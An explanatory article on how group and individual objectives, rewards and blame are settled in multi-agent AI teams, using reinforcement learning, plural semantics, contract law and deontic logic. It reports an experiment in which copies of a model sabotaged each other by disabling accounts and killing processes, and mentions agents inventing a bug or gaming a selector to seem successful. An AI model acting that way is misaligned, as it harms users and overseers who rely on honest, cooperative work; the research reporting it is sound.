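# Collective and individual objectives and credit in multi-agent AI tasks

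## What must be settled when several agents share a task

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called *agents*, that act in the same setting, each choosing its own actions towards a goal. In the AI products of 2026, agents are mostly language models that use tools to read files, run code, search the web and send each other messages. Developers with a large job often put one agent, the *orchestrator*, in charge of splitting it, assigning the parts to *subagents* and combining their results. Other groups of agents have no orchestrator and divide the work among themselves. Either way, somebody has to decide what the group is responsible for as a whole and what each member is responsible for individually, and has to decide this again when assigning reward or blame.

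Some of these teams are already too large for a person to watch every member. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reports that Kimi K2.6 coordinates up to 300 subagents, up from 100 in the previous version. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey by Chenchen Zhang (2026), treats these figures as the company's own claim, not an independent measurement. A larger team also does not reliably do better work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* by Lingming Zhang (2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that delegates to subagents at building a whole program from a specification. Delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost, though it helped more on hard tasks. With so small a gain, a team that misreads its instructions and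 does the same work three times could easily lose all of it.

### One instruction, four open questions

Suppose a user tells three agents, A, B and C, "Review the twelve files and report two bugs." To carry this out, the agents must fill in at least four things the instruction leaves open.

*Who must do the work?* Each agent might read all twelve files, which makes 36 file reviews, or they might take four files each, which makes twelve. "Two bugs" could likewise mean two from the group or two from every agent, so up to six. Linguists call the possible readings collective, distributive and cumulative, and ordinary English allows all of them here.

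*What counts as success?* If A and B report the same bug and C reports nothing, the team has made two reports but found only one bug. If A finds two bugs in the first file and everyone stops, the team has met the "report" half of the instruction and ignored the "review" half. If the files contain only one bug, an honest team can't succeed by the letter of the instruction, while a team that makes up a second bug might appear to.

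*Who receives the reward?* If a developer trains the agents on jobs like this one, each agent must receive a numerical reward at the end. All three could receive the same reward, or each could receive one based on what it found itself.

*Who is responsible for a failure?* A month later, the user finds a serious bug in file nine. The fault might lie with the agent assigned to that file (if there was one), with an orchestrator that never assigned it, with all three agents, or with the user, whose request was vague.

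Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company gave 45 agents the same prompt, asking them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The agents could coordinate on a shared forum. For comparison, the researchers assigned independent agents to separate sections of the code. With Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities over 27 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the independent agents found 21 over 6.5 million.

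That comparison overstates the difference, because about half of the 266 vulnerabilities lay outside the core directories that the independent agents were told to search. Inside those directories, the two arrangements found about the same number of vulnerabilities per token. More importantly, only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so who does the work can change which bugs a team finds as well as how many tokens the search uses. By contrast, Anthropic gave the agents no say in what counted as success. A separate arbiter agent ruled on whether each submission was valid and new, so a second report of the same bug did not count.

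### The answers are independent

How a team divides the work doesn't determine whether each agent should be rewarded and blamed only for its own part. For example, agents A, B and C could take four files each and share one score for the finished report.

It can also work jointly while each agent gets its own grade. The three agents could discuss every file together, after which a grader scores each on the bugs it was first to name. Researchers can even slide between the two ways of scoring without touching the work. In one experiment in *COSAC* (2026), four small language models answer science questions in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones wrote. Their reward is

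r(α) = α · r_ind + (1 − α) · r_cons

where r_ind scores individual correctness, r_cons scores correct consensus, and α is 0, 0.5 or 1. At α = 1 the reward depends only on whether individuals are right. At α = 0 it depends only on whether the team agrees on the right answer. The set-up of four agents speaking in sequence stays the same throughout.

Agents that earn the same credit can also deserve different blame. Suppose A finds both bugs. B reads its four files carefully and reports nothing, because they contain no bugs. C marks its four files, including file nine, as clean without opening them. The report lists two real bugs, so the team has succeeded under the literal wording of the instruction. Removing either B or C would leave the result unchanged. If credit depends on that test, both get zero, so it can't distinguish B, which did its job, from C, which vouched for a file it never read.

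*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on the earlier Kimi model, similarly notes that in training, the final answer can be correct even if some subagents made mistakes, and wrong even if some made none.

A team can also settle who does each task and still leave nobody responsible for the whole. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had this problem when it set hundreds of agents to build a web browser. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* reports Cursor's account from January 2026. At first the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, where each agent had to lock a task before starting it to prevent duplicate work. Some held their locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. They also made small, safe changes and avoided hard tasks, and none took responsibility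 for making the whole browser work. Cursor then split the roles into planners that create tasks, workers that complete them, and a judge that decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is finished. This worked, but Cursor also found that prompts and the choice of model mattered a great deal, so the new roles may not fully explain the improvement.

### Objectives, rewards and the standard model of a team

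An *objective* is what an agent or a team should bring about. Somebody can state it in words (like the user's sentence about twelve files), in a formula or as a reward. *Reinforcement learning* trains an agent with rewards, which are numbers it receives after it acts. An algorithm adjusts the agent's *policy* so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on what the agent has observed.

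A *team reward*, written R, is a single numerical score for the joint result, given unchanged to every agent. An *individual reward*, R_i, is a number computed for agent i from its own actions or results. For the twelve files, R might be 1 if the report lists two different real bugs and 0 otherwise, and R_i might be the number of real bugs that agent i reported. If A reports two different real bugs and the others report none, all three agents receive 1 under the team reward, but under individual rewards A receives 2 and B and C receive 0.

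*Credit assignment* means working out how much each agent, or each of its actions, contributed to a joint result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes a training method, M-GRPO, that handles these two levels separately. M-GRPO estimates credit between agents by comparing outcomes across different team compositions, then estimates credit within each agent's own sequence of actions. In the running example, this means working out how much of the success was A's, and then which of A's steps led to the bugs. The Shapley value, one of many rules for dividing credit between agents, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble.

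Researchers usually model a cooperative team as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. The world has a state, which here consists of the contents of the twelve files and the record of who has opened what. Each agent observes only part of that state, such as the files it has opened and the messages it has received. At each step, every agent uses its own observations to choose an action, such as opening a file, reporting a bug or writing to a colleague. The actions together move the world to a new state, and the whole team receives a single reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions.

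A solution is a *joint policy*, π = (π_A, π_B, π_C), which contains one policy for each agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the problem is cooperative because the agents share a reward, and that its execution is decentralised because each agent has its own local view. If each agent has its own reward instead, the model becomes the more general partially observable stochastic game, in which agents may cooperate, compete or do both.

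Not every paper that uses the term Dec-POMDP gives its agents a single team reward. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) uses the term, but it gives agent i its own reward r_i at each step and has it maximise its own total, R_i = Σ_t r_i. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the single team reward. Readers can therefore tell whether a paper's agents share a goal from how it defines the reward, but not from the label.

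The textbook model fits teams of language-model agents imperfectly because it fixes the team's membership at the start, whereas an orchestrator can create and dismiss subagents during a job. Chenchen Zhang therefore adds actions for creating and removing agents, and presents the result as a way of organising the literature, not as a new theory.

### The incentive problem and the estimation problem

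Discussions of "credit" often conflate two problems in training an agent to serve a team's goal. The *incentive problem* is whether an agent serves the team's objective by pursuing its own. The *estimation problem* is whether a learning algorithm can tell what the agent contributed. An agent with the right objective can still learn almost nothing because its effect is hard to distinguish from those of the other agents. Accurate measurement also does not prevent an agent from being rewarded for the wrong thing.

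Incentives can conflict even when no reward is involved. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model each had to port the same software to a different programming language, though only one could succeed. At first, none knew about the others. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that killed each other's processes in a loop. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so these figures don't show how often agents fight in ordinary use. Measuring each agent's contribution better would not have helped, because the three objectives were incompatible from the start.

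A reward can produce the same kind of clash. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, study systems in which several agents each write an answer and a selection mechanism uses only one. Suppose B's report would score 0.9 and A's 0.6, and the mechanism picks B's. If only the selected agent receives a reward, A can gain by making its report look more convincing without making it any better. When the mechanism switches to A, A's reward rises by 0.6, from 0 to 0.6, while the team's falls by 0.3, from 0.9 to 0.6. The difference between those two changes is 0.9, the reward B loses. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that, in general, rewarding only the selected agent biases learning, and that the bias equals the reward the agent takes from its competitors.

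Giving every agent the team reward removes that bias. On average it pushes each policy in the direction that improves the team's result, but the signal is noisy because each agent's update also depends on the other agents' luck. Suppose the team reward is the number of bugs found, and each agent finds one bug or none, independently of the others. C finds one with probability 0.5 if it reads carefully and 0.1 if it skims, while each of its colleagues always has a probability of 0.5. Careful reading then adds an average of 0.4 bugs per job to both C's own count and the team's total, so C's incentive is the same under either reward, whatever the size of the team. The effect is much harder to detect in a large team's total. A rough test for telling a real effect from chance is whether the difference is at least twice its standard error. Reaching that point takes about 9 jobs of each kind with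 C's own count, about 34 with the total for a team of three, and about 1,250 with the total for a team of 100.

More data or a better estimator will help with noise. Ben-Gal and Tong subtract from the shared reward a baseline that ignores the agent's own output, and prove that this can help only by reducing noise, because it doesn't change the direction of learning. In their training runs with nine agents, the agents learned faster with one such signal than with the plain shared reward. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, estimate a message's effect directly by replacing it in a recorded run, letting the team continue to the end, and comparing the rewards. But no amount of data will fix a reward for the wrong thing. Even under a team reward, agents may free-ride, contributing little while receiving a share, if effort has a downside for them that the reward leaves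 out.

*Kimi K2.5* contains both problems in one design. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and froze the subagents, partly because a single final score says so little about which of them did well. That avoids one estimation problem by leaving most of the team out of the training. The orchestrator's reward then had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the finished task. The term r_parallel rewards creating subagents, because an untrained orchestrator tended to do everything with a single agent. But an orchestrator could earn this reward by creating many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. To discourage this, Moonshot added r_finish, which rewards subtasks that subagents complete. It also reduced the weights of both terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that by the end only the result of the task counted.

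## How an instruction to several agents can be read

The instruction "Review the twelve files and report two bugs" omits its subject, "you", as English imperatives usually do. Because "you" has the same form for one agent or three, the instruction can have a distributive, collective or cumulative reading. Each reading requires different work from agents A, B and C.

On the *distributive reading*, the instruction applies in full to each agent, so A, B and C each review twelve files and report two bugs. On the *collective reading*, the instruction applies to the group as a whole, so the three agents review the files together and produce one joint report of two bugs. The *cumulative reading* requires only that the agents' separate acts add up to twelve file reviews and two bugs, no matter which agents find them.

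The two halves of the instruction can also take different readings. The agents might divide the reviewing while each reports two bugs, or they might all read everything and report only two bugs between them. English allows such mixtures, as in Yoad Winter's example "Three students met in the bar and had a beer". Students can only meet as a group, but they usually have a beer each. *Distributivity, collectivity, and cumulativity*, Champollion's handbook survey of this research, treats the example as a problem for theories that place the ambiguity in the subject ("three students"). Most linguists now place it in the verb phrase, so each verb phrase in an instruction can have its own reading.

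| Reading | File reviews | Bugs to report |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | 36 | Two from each agent, so six reports |
| Collective | 12, each by the whole group | Two, in one joint report |
| Cumulative | 12, shared out | Two in total |
| Mixed: shared reviewing, separate reporting | 12, shared out | Two from each agent, so six reports |
| Mixed: separate reviewing, shared reporting | 36 | Two in total |

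Six bug reports can describe fewer than six bugs. Champollion notes that "The boys lifted a box" can be true on its distributive reading even if every boy lifted the same box. Similarly, A, B and C would each comply if they all reported the same two bugs. The first mixed reading has a different problem. If all the bugs are in the files that A took, B and C have no real bugs to report.

### The distributivity operator

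A *predicate* is the part of a sentence that describes its subject, such as "sleep" or "report two bugs". Most formal theories of plural predicates go back to the linguist Godehard Link. *Plurals* (Mery, Moot and Retoré, 2014) summarises his system. Link treated a group as an object of the same kind as its members, and wrote the group of A and B as A ⊕ B. An object a is part of an object b, written a ≤ b, when adding a to b changes nothing (a ⊕ b = b). An individual, or *atom*, has no part except itself. Here A, B and C are atoms, and the team is X = A ⊕ B ⊕ C.

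If P is "report two bugs", the collective reading is just P(X): the group reports two bugs. The distributive reading needs an extra operator, D:

D(P)(X) is true if and only if P(y) is true for every atom y ≤ X.

So D(P)(X) means P(A) and P(B) and P(C). P includes the number two, so D applies that number to each agent separately. In most sentences D is silent, so hearers have to work out whether it is there. Champollion argues in *Overt distributivity in algebraic event semantics* that the English word "each" expresses D out loud.

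Some verbs allow only one reading. Only individuals nod or sleep, and only groups gather or meet. Champollion sorts predicates by putting them into two frames, "Three people …" and "Three people each …". A predicate is distributive if both sentences are acceptable and each implies the other. "Sleep" passes this test, but "gather" fails because "Three people each gathered" isn't acceptable. With "write a report", both sentences are acceptable, but the first doesn't imply the second, because "Three people wrote a report" can describe a single report with three authors. Linguists call predicates like this *mixed*. Many jobs that people give to agents are mixed, such as "report two bugs", "build a website" or "write a summary".

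A verb can also distribute over its object but not its subject. "The police officers killed Bonnie and Clyde" implies that they killed Bonnie, but not that Sheriff Jordan, one of the officers, killed both. "Review" seems to work the same way. If the agents reviewed the files, at least one of them reviewed file nine, but it might not have been C.

### Cumulative readings and covers

The D operator can't produce the cumulative reading, which relates two groups to each other. A standard example is "Three boys saw two girls". If X is the first group, Y the second and R the relation between their members, the cumulative reading is true when

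- for every x in X there is some y in Y such that R(x, y), and
- for every y in Y there is some x in X such that R(x, y).

For the twelve files, this means that every agent reviews at least one file and every file has at least one reviewer. That is stricter than most users would want, because if A reviews all twelve files while B and C do nothing, the first condition fails even though every file has a reviewer. With three agents and only two bugs, the first condition requires every agent to report a bug, so at least two agents must report the same one. A user who wants two bugs, no matter who finds them, cares only about the second condition.

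Everyday speech allows exceptions that the formula doesn't. Champollion cites the sentence "At the end of the press conference, the reporters asked the president questions", which people accept even if some reporters stayed silent. People can likewise accept the message "the agents reviewed the files" as true when C reviewed none. Phrases with a bare number, such as "three agents", don't seem to allow these exceptions.

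The "two" in an instruction to report two bugs could mean "exactly two" or "at least two". Remko Scha, one of the two linguists who first described cumulative readings, took "exactly" to be part of the literal meaning of the numbers in them. Most authors now follow Manfred Krifka, who held that hearers infer "exactly". On Krifka's view, a team that reports five bugs has followed the literal instruction, though the user may have wanted only two.

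A predicate can also apply to subgroups of X. A *cover* of X is a set of subgroups that together include every member, and on a *cover reading* the predicate holds of each subgroup. The usual example is "Rodgers, Hammerstein and Hart wrote musicals". According to Champollion, the three never wrote a musical together and none wrote one alone, but Rodgers and Hammerstein wrote *Oklahoma!* and Rodgers and Hart wrote *On Your Toes*. The distributive reading is the special case where every subgroup has one member, and the collective reading is the case where the only subgroup is X itself. If the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C each review four files, every file gets two readers and the total is 24 individual reviews, which matches no row of the table.

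Linguists disagree about how freely people form such subgroups. Suppose that three agents each report exactly two bugs, all different. "The agents reported exactly two bugs" is true of each agent, and "The agents reported exactly six bugs" is true of the total. But "The agents reported exactly four bugs" sounds false, even though every pair of agents reported four. Peter Lasersohn made this point with the pay of three teaching assistants. Roger Schwarzschild answered that the context has to make a division obvious. In a shop that displays shoes in pairs, "The shoes cost fifty dollars" can mean that each pair costs fifty dollars, but "The suitcases weigh fifty pounds" can't refer to the weight of two suitcases out of five. So if an orchestrator has already put its agents into pairs, "write a report" might mean one report per pair.

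### Open meanings and negation

Reyle (1995), in *Co-Indexing Labelled DRSs to Represent and Reason with Ambiguities*, points out that hearers often accept a plural sentence as true without choosing one of these readings, and that the speaker may not have chosen one either. This does no harm in conversation, where somebody who hears that five software companies bought thirteen computers can follow the story without knowing which company bought what. An agent with a job to do can't leave the reading undecided, because it has to either open file nine or not.

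Prohibitions are easier to follow. Schwarzschild and Angelika Kratzer discuss a mobster who tells his underling, "better make sure those guys don't win a car this week". The underling has to stop them from winning a car jointly or separately. If the sentence were ambiguous, he could obey by satisfying either reading, which is not enough. Schwarzschild and Kratzer conclude that such sentences have one broad meaning that covers both cases. Whether or not they are right, "Do not delete a file" forbids deletion by any agent alone and by all of them together, so the agents don't have to guess which reading the user meant.

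Negation also changes what "the files" implies. "The agents did not check the files" suggests that no agent checked any file, which is a much stronger claim than that the job is incomplete. Linguists call this effect *homogeneity*. With three agents and twelve files, the negative sentence suggests that none of the 36 possible pairings of an agent and a file led to a check. The positive sentence, "The agents checked the files", requires only that each file was checked at least once. If the agents checked just six files, neither sentence is right, but "The agents did not check all the files" is, because it is true if they missed even one. An orchestrator reporting on unfinished work would do better to list the unchecked files.

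### "Respectively"

The word "respectively" pairs the items of two lists in order. "A, B and C review files 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, respectively" gives files 1–4 to A, 5–8 to B and 9–12 to C. *What does the Failure to Reason with "Respectively" … Tell Us about Language Models?* (Cui, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the special case of the cumulative reading in which each member of one group goes with exactly one member of the other.

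People sometimes infer the pairing without the word "respectively". From "Emiliano Zapata and Gerhart Münch died in Morelos and Michoacán", readers conclude that Zapata died in Morelos, because a person can die in only one place. "John and Mary ate a falafel and a tortilla" is ambiguous, because each of them might have eaten both. Two agents can likewise review the same file, so "A and B review the parser and the test suite" could mean two reviews, one by each agent, or four, two by each.

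### Which reading people prefer

In experiments, people usually prefer a non-distributive reading of sentences with mixed predicates, such as "Three boys built a raft", which can mean one shared raft or one raft per boy. Champollion describes three studies of such sentences. Brooks and Braine asked adults which of two pictures better matched each sentence, and most chose the picture of the collective reading over the picture of the distributive one. Kaup and colleagues gave German speakers similar sentences with "they" as the subject, and four out of five participants read them non-distributively. Pagliarini and colleagues showed Italian speakers a picture and asked whether a sentence with a plural such as "the boys" was true of it. Fewer accepted the sentence when the picture showed the distributive reading than when it showed the collective one.

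Reading times suggest that people make this choice early. In 1999, Frazier and colleagues tracked readers' eyes as they read sentences such as "Sam and Maria carried one suitcase each at the airport" and compared these with versions that had "together" in place of "each". Readers slowed down and looked back more after "each". The difference disappeared when the word came straight after the names ("Sam and Maria each carried one suitcase"). Frazier and colleagues concluded that readers first assume a non-distributive reading and have to revise it when a late "each" contradicts it. This counts against the single broad meaning that Schwarzschild and Kratzer proposed, because readers who had left the question open would have nothing to revise. Dotlačil and Brasoveanu (2015), in *Processing pluralities*, cite two later studies that confirmed the preference for the collective reading.

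Dotlačil and Brasoveanu, in *The representation and processing of distributivity*, found the preference only where a reader has to apply the distributive reading to a whole phrase, as the D operator does, and not for verbs such as "win", whose own meaning supplies that reading. One explanation for the preference, from Dotlačil, is that hearers consider what else the speaker could have said. A speaker who meant one raft per boy could easily have said "each", so its absence suggests a shared raft. Children seem to start reasoning like this at around eleven, after they have learned that "each" is distributive.

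Recent experience can also shift how people read an instruction. In *Plural priming revisited*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues had people read sentences such as "Two hearts are connected to three squares" and choose between pictures. The distributive reading is that each heart is connected to three squares, which the hearts may share, while the cumulative reading is that there are three squares in all. Some trials offered a picture that fitted only one reading, to steer people towards it before the next sentence. An earlier study had found that the distributive reading carried over more strongly than the cumulative one. Jiang and colleagues added a neutral baseline and found that only the reading people favoured less at the outset carried over to a sizable degree. After several "each of you" instructions, people, at least, may therefore read the next one distributively.

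"Report two bugs" is a phrase of the "build a raft" type, so these results suggest that most people would expect two bugs from the team, not six. This is an extrapolation, because the participants judged or read descriptions of events rather than carrying out an instruction. The three studies that Champollion describes also compared the distributive reading with collective or non-distributive ones, so they can't show whether people would expect the agents to work together or to add up what each had found alone.

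### How language models read plurals

Three studies from 2020 to 2023 tested how language models handle plurals. The models are now long out of date. Two of the studies used *natural language inference*, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, built 328 pairs of sentences, each a premise and a possible conclusion, and tested six models on them. Half the pairs used distributive predicates, as in "Mia and Lin laughed", from which it follows that Mia laughed. The other half used mixed predicates, as in "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", from which it doesn't strictly follow that Mia pushed a rock, since she may only have helped. All six models were right about every distributive pair, but they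 also accepted the inference in all but one of the 984 judgements on mixed pairs, so their accuracy there was close to zero.

But the models had learned some things that their accuracy doesn't show. Ban and colleagues also measured how the odds of rejecting the inference changed when they replaced a distributive predicate with a mixed one. The odds rose significantly in five of the six models, by an average factor of about 2.4 in the most sensitive one. Those five models were less sure of the inference in the rock example than in the laughter example, though almost never unsure enough to change their answer. The human annotators also disagreed more about the mixed predicates, which makes the "correct" answer less certain. In a team of agents, the same mistake would be to infer "A reviewed file nine" from "A and B reviewed file nine" when A had read only the first half.

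Cui and colleagues tested "respectively" in the same way, with false conclusions such as "Zapata died in Michoacán" and "Zapata died in Morelos and Michoacán". Without training on such sentences, the best model scored 68.5% when the word was present and 43.7% when it had to infer the pairing without the word. When the word was missing, it rejected only 2.4% of the conclusions that gave one person both places. After training on 128 examples that contained the word, it scored 100% both with and without it. On a separate set of sentences from dictionaries and a writing blog, human annotators gave the expected answer at least 90% of the time.

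In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) taught BERT and GPT-2 an invented plural noun, "wuz", from five sentences that were either distributive, such as "The wuz nodded in unison", or collective, such as "The wuz gathered quietly". Both kinds helped the models choose "themselves" over "himself", and the distributive kind helped more. The test measures whether a model can tell that a noun is plural, but it doesn't measure how the model would divide a job.

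These scores are a poor guide to the models of 2026, which may well handle "respectively" easily. But even a better model can't infer which reading the user meant if the user never chose one, and it has no single right answer to learn where human readers disagree.

### Words that settle the reading

A user can usually avoid most of the guessing by adding a few words of ordinary English. Contract lawyers also have stock phrases for joint duties, and some formal languages can specify the number of agents.

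"Each" makes an instruction distributive. The eye-tracking results suggest putting it early, next to the agents' names. The effect of "every" depends on which noun it goes with. Champollion gives Kratzer's example "Three copy editors caught every mistake in the manuscript", which can be true if the editors caught different mistakes. If the subject is "every copy editor", the editors can't share a total like this. So "the three agents must review every file" lets the agents divide the files, while "every agent must review the twelve files" means that each of the three reviews all twelve, for 36 reviews.

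"All" is less reliable. For some English speakers, "All the students in my class performed *Hamlet*" can describe one joint production, while for others it can only mean that each student performed it. Agents told "All of you, write a report" might therefore write one report together or one each.

The word "together" makes the group reading explicit in "record a song together", as Mery and colleagues note. With other verbs, it may mean only that people do something alongside each other. Yu and colleagues class "ate together" as distributive because each person eats. "Review the files together" is ambiguous in the same way, since three agents could each read all twelve files at the same time. "One report in total" is safer because it specifies the number of reports.

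The noun also affects how an instruction can be read. In *Two kinds of distributivity*, De Vries (2017) argues that the D operator works with plurals such as "the girls" but not with group nouns such as "the group of girls". By that argument, "The team must write a report" asks for one report, while "The agents must write a report" could ask for one from each agent.

With these words, the running example has a clear version for each reading:

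- *Distributive:* "Each of you must review all twelve files and report two different bugs. Send three separate reports."
- *Collective:* "Go through all twelve files as a group. Send one report in total, listing two bugs that you have all agreed on."
- *Cumulative:* "Divide the twelve files between you, so that exactly one of you reviews each file. Report two different bugs in total, whoever finds them."
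- *Mixed, with shared reviewing:* "Divide the twelve files between you, so that exactly one of you reviews each file. Each of you must then report two different bugs from your own files."
- *Mixed, with shared reporting:* "Each of you must review all twelve files. Then send one report in total, listing two different bugs."

Even these versions don't define a bug, set how carefully an agent must read, or cover files that contain only one bug. The versions with a joint report don't name the agent that writes and sends it. "Divide the twelve files between you" doesn't specify which agent gets which file. There are 519,156 ways to give each file to exactly one agent so that every agent gets at least one, and 34,650 if every agent gets four. If the agents choose separately, two of them may pick file one while nobody picks file nine. The user can prevent this by listing the agents and their files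 in matching order and adding "respectively", or can leave the division to an orchestrator.

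## Joint and separate duties in contract law and the logic of obligation

Contract lawyers face the same ambiguity whenever several people make one promise. If a contract provides that four debtors owe a creditor €100, each might owe €25, or each might owe the whole €100 until somebody has paid it. Meier uses this example in *Solidary Obligations* (2012) and notes that every European legal system recognises both arrangements. A debtor here can owe work as well as money.

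### Owing the whole or owing a share

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation in Rome, publishes model rules for international commercial contracts. Under UNIDROIT's *Chapter 11*, obligations are *joint and several* when each debtor owes the whole, and *separate* when each owes only its own share. The Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model code that European legal scholars wrote, has different names for these and adds a third category. Von Bar, Clive and colleagues (2009), in *Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law*, define the three as follows:

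- *Solidary:* each debtor must perform in full, and the creditor may demand performance from any of them until it has received the whole. This is the civil-law name for "joint and several".
- *Divided:* each debtor must perform only a part, and the creditor may demand only that part. This is what UNIDROIT calls "separate".
- *Joint:* the debtors must perform together, and the creditor may demand performance only from all of them together.

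Under both a solidary obligation and the distributive reading, each person is liable for the whole, but solidary debtors owe only one performance between them. If A, B and C had a solidary obligation to review twelve files, the user could demand all twelve reviews from C alone, but after twelve reviews nobody would owe anything. On the distributive reading, they would owe 36 reviews in total. Roman law had a distributive rule for theft. According to Meier, each of several thieves was liable for the full amount, and the victim could collect it from every one of them.

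The word "joint" is even more likely to mislead. In the Draft Common Frame of Reference, it means that the debtors must perform together. In English law, joint debtors each owe the whole, but the creditor traditionally had to sue them together. Under the Louisiana Civil Code's *Joint obligations for obligors or obligees* (1984), an obligation is joint when the debtors owe one performance together but none of them owes the whole. If the performance is divisible, each owes only a portion. Under the same code's *Several obligations; effects* (2011), an obligation is "several" when each debtor owes a separate performance. "You are jointly responsible for the files" could therefore make C answerable for twelve files or for four, depending on which definition applies.

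When a contract doesn't specify how debtors are liable, both sets of model rules make them jointly and severally liable. Fontaine (2007), in *Plurality of Obligors and/or Obligees*, points out that this favours the creditor, who can choose whom to pursue and doesn't lose out when one debtor goes bankrupt. The circumstances can override the default. For example, insurers who share a large risk do so because none could carry it alone, so UNIDROIT accepts that each may owe only its share even if the contract doesn't mention shares.

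According to Meier, Germany, Italy and, in substance, England presume by default that obligations are solidary, while France, Austria and the Netherlands presume that they are separate. Louisiana also requires a clear expression of intent or a rule of law for an obligation to be solidary, under the Louisiana Civil Code's *Solidarity not presumed* (1984). Meier considers the solidary default more practical because it needs fewer exceptions, though courts usually don't apply it when there are many debtors and the risk to each is very high.

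All of this applies only if the debtors owe the *same* obligation. UNIDROIT gives the example of an aeroplane on which one subcontractor shapes the wings and another works on the electronics. They owe different obligations, so they are not co-debtors.

### A debt of 90, with one debtor who can't pay

Suppose three companies, D, E and F, borrow 90 from a bank in equal shares, and F goes bankrupt with nothing left.

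If the debt is joint and several, the bank can claim 90 from D, 90 from E, or any combination, as long as it collects no more than 90 in total. Say D pays everything. The rules for what happens next are almost identical in the two sets of model rules:

1. D's own share is 90 / 3 = 30, so D has paid 60 too much.
2. D has a right of *recourse*, which means it can recover the excess from the others, up to the share that each has left unpaid. It can claim 30 from E and 30 from F.
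3. F can't pay. Once D has made all reasonable efforts to collect, the missing 30 is spread over the remaining debtors in proportion to their shares, including D itself. That adds 15 to each share.
4. D therefore recovers 30 + 15 = 45 from E.

If the debt is divided, the bank can claim only 30 from each company. It collects 60, and neither D nor E has to make up the rest.

| Type of debt | Most the bank can claim from one debtor | D bears | E bears | F bears | Bank loses |
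|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | 90 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

So the choice between the two decides who bears the risk that a debtor can't pay. The final split of the loss doesn't depend on whom the bank pursues first. If D had paid 60 and E 30, D could claim 15 from E, and each would again bear 45. If D, E and F had agreed on shares of 45, 30 and 15, D and E would split F's missing 15 in proportion to their shares, with D bearing 9 and E 6.

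When several people are liable for the same damage, von Bar and colleagues' rules divide the liability equally among them by default, but allow a different split if it is more appropriate, particularly in view of who was at fault. The split affects only what the people liable owe one another, so the victim can still claim the full amount from any of them.

### Work that no debtor can do alone

Money is interchangeable, but one musician can't perform a string quartet's concert alone. Meier reports that German legal writers therefore proposed a "common obligation", in which the creditor can demand the concert only from all four musicians together. The "joint" category in the Draft Common Frame of Reference comes from this idea.

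Fontaine, who was advising UNIDROIT on whether to adopt the extra category, doubted that anyone needed it. Each musician might promise only to play their own part, in which case only the one who fails to play is liable. Or all of them might accept joint and several liability. The flautist would then be liable for the full loss if the cellist didn't turn up, but wouldn't have to play the cello part. UNIDROIT's final rules leave the category out, though they mention the quartet in a comment. The Draft Common Frame of Reference keeps the category, but the musicians' liability becomes solidary (joint and several) if the creditor claims money because the concert never took place.

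Fontaine's point is useful beyond concerts because it shows that a person can be responsible for a result without having a duty, or even the ability, to do all the work.

### What a group ought to do

Contract law sets out what a creditor may demand under a promise. *Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, studies which statements about what people ought to do follow from others. "A, B and C ought to bring about p" does not always imply "A ought to bring about p", which is one reason group duties need a separate theory.

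The philosopher John Horty built a standard account of why. Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, defines what an agent ought to do by comparing its available actions, and *Group Oughts* (2001), a chapter of his later book, extends the definition to groups. One action *dominates* another if it turns out at least as well whatever everybody else does, and better in at least one case. When there are finitely many actions, the definition amounts to this:

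Group G ought to see to it that p if and only if every undominated action open to G guarantees p.

An action of a group is a combination of its members' actions, and a single agent is a group of one.

Suppose A is editing a file that defines a function and B is editing a file that calls it. The function has a misleading name, and they ought to change it. If both agents change the name in their files, the result is worth 10. If neither does, the code still runs and is worth 6. If only one does, the program crashes and is worth 0.

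| | B renames | B leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| A renames | 10 | 0 |
| A leaves it | 0 | 6 |

The best action for A and B as a pair is for both to rename, so the pair ought to see to it that both files have the new name. But A on its own has no best action. Renaming is better if B renames (10 against 0) and worse if B doesn't (0 against 6), so neither option dominates. A therefore has no obligation to rename, and by the same reasoning neither does B. If both leave the old name in place, the pair has failed to do what it ought, although neither agent has broken an individual obligation.

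*The irreducibility of collective obligations* (Tamminga and Hindriks, 2019) extends Horty's theory and uses it to explain why a joint obligation does not split in the way that an obligation to bring about two results does. "A ought to bring about p and q" implies that A ought to bring about p. In "A and B together ought to bring about p", however, the "and" joins agents rather than results, and no rule of ordinary logic allows it to be split.

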